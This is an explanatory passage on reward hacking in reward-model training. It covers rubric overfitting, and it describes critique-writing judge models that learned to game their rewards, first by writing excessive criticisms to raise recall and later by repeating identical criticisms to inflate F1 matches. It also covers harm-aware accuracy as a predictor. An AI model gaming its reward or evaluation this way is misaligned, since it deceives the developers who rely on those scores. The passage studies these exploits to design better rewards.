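Shan and Shao describe exploitation as overfitting to one fixed list of criteria. The list is only one way to describe quality, and the policy learns that wording. In their framework, the reward can be averaged over several lists for the same prompt. If a trick satisfies a criterion on only one of five lists, averaging cuts its gain to a fifth. Averaging doesn't help if the same judge applies all five lists and makes the same mistake each time.

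Other systems revise the criteria as the policy changes. According to the survey, the criteria can then drift, and errors can feed back into them from the policy. The habit that spread from OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward shows how much a learned behaviour can differ from the trait designers meant to encourage.

### Judges that exploited their own rewards

Some reward models write a critique of two responses before naming the better one, and developers also train these models by reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model can choose correctly by guessing. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly.

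They therefore added a reward for making the same points as a human critic. Their first version used *recall*, the share of the human's points that the judge also made. The judge learned to write too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse.

A judge can raise its recall by making more points. If the human made two points, a judge that makes two and matches one has a recall of 0.5, while a judge that makes twenty and covers both of the human's has a recall of 1, although only a tenth of its points match. Recall had been the most accurate measure on a set of 49 fixed critiques, agreeing with the researchers' own labels 94% of the time, but that test did not show what a judge would do to maximise recall.

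The researchers switched to the *F1 score*, which combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's points that match:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The judge with twenty points now scores only 0.18. The final reward was 0 for a wrong choice and 1 + λF for a right one, where F is 1 if the F1 score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. To reduce the need for human critiques, a second reward model, MetaRM, was trained to predict this reward where no human critique was available.

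In long training runs, the judge learned a new exploit, which was to repeat identical criticisms. Its responses became extremely long, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct choices fell. This may have happened because the model comparing the critiques counted repeats as separate matches. A judge with one matching and one unmatched point has an F1 score of 0.5, just too low to earn the bonus. If it states the matching point eight times and each counts as a match, its precision rises to 0.89 and its F1 score to 0.64. The researchers then told the comparing model to check for repetition first.

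Giving the bonus only for correct choices had not prevented this. With λ = 1, a judge that is right 60% of the time and gets the bonus on every correct choice averages a reward of 1.2, while one that is right 85% of the time but gets the bonus on 30% of its correct choices averages about 1.1.

The added reward still helped, but by less than the paper reports. Wang and colleagues give an average accuracy of 64.8% over seven tests, up from 61.6% without the critique reward. But the seven scores they list for the full method average 63.4%, so the gain is about 2 points. By the same calculation, giving the bonus only for correct choices added 0.6 points.

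A more practical test used two judges as reward models to train another language model. The policy trained with the critique-rewarded judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and it produced shorter responses. Updating MetaRM throughout training also helped, because a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

### How poorly accuracy predicts the result

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on fixed pairs of responses. Shang and colleagues tried to improve this measure by ignoring errors that are unlikely to affect training. If a response scores below the policy's current average, training generally makes it less likely, so a slightly inflated score matters little.

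Suppose the policy's average score is 0.5, and a reward model gives 0.2 to the better of two responses and 0.4 to the worse one. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but *harm-aware accuracy* does not, because the worse response still scores below the policy's average. Harm-aware accuracy therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

The researchers trained each of four language models with 13 reward models, running every combination three times. ArmoRM again stood in for the true objective. The researchers then ranked the reward models by accuracy and by how much they improved the true objective, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

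Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. With only 13 reward models per language model, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

The measure also doesn't account for the fact that, in the example, training makes the better response less likely too, which does harm if that response is the best available. Like ordinary accuracy, the measure doesn't show when a reward model's scores are too close together to learn from.

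A short trial run measures the effect on a policy directly, but it can also mislead. Fu and colleagues' training methods had nearly equal win rates at their best points, and only further training showed which would collapse.
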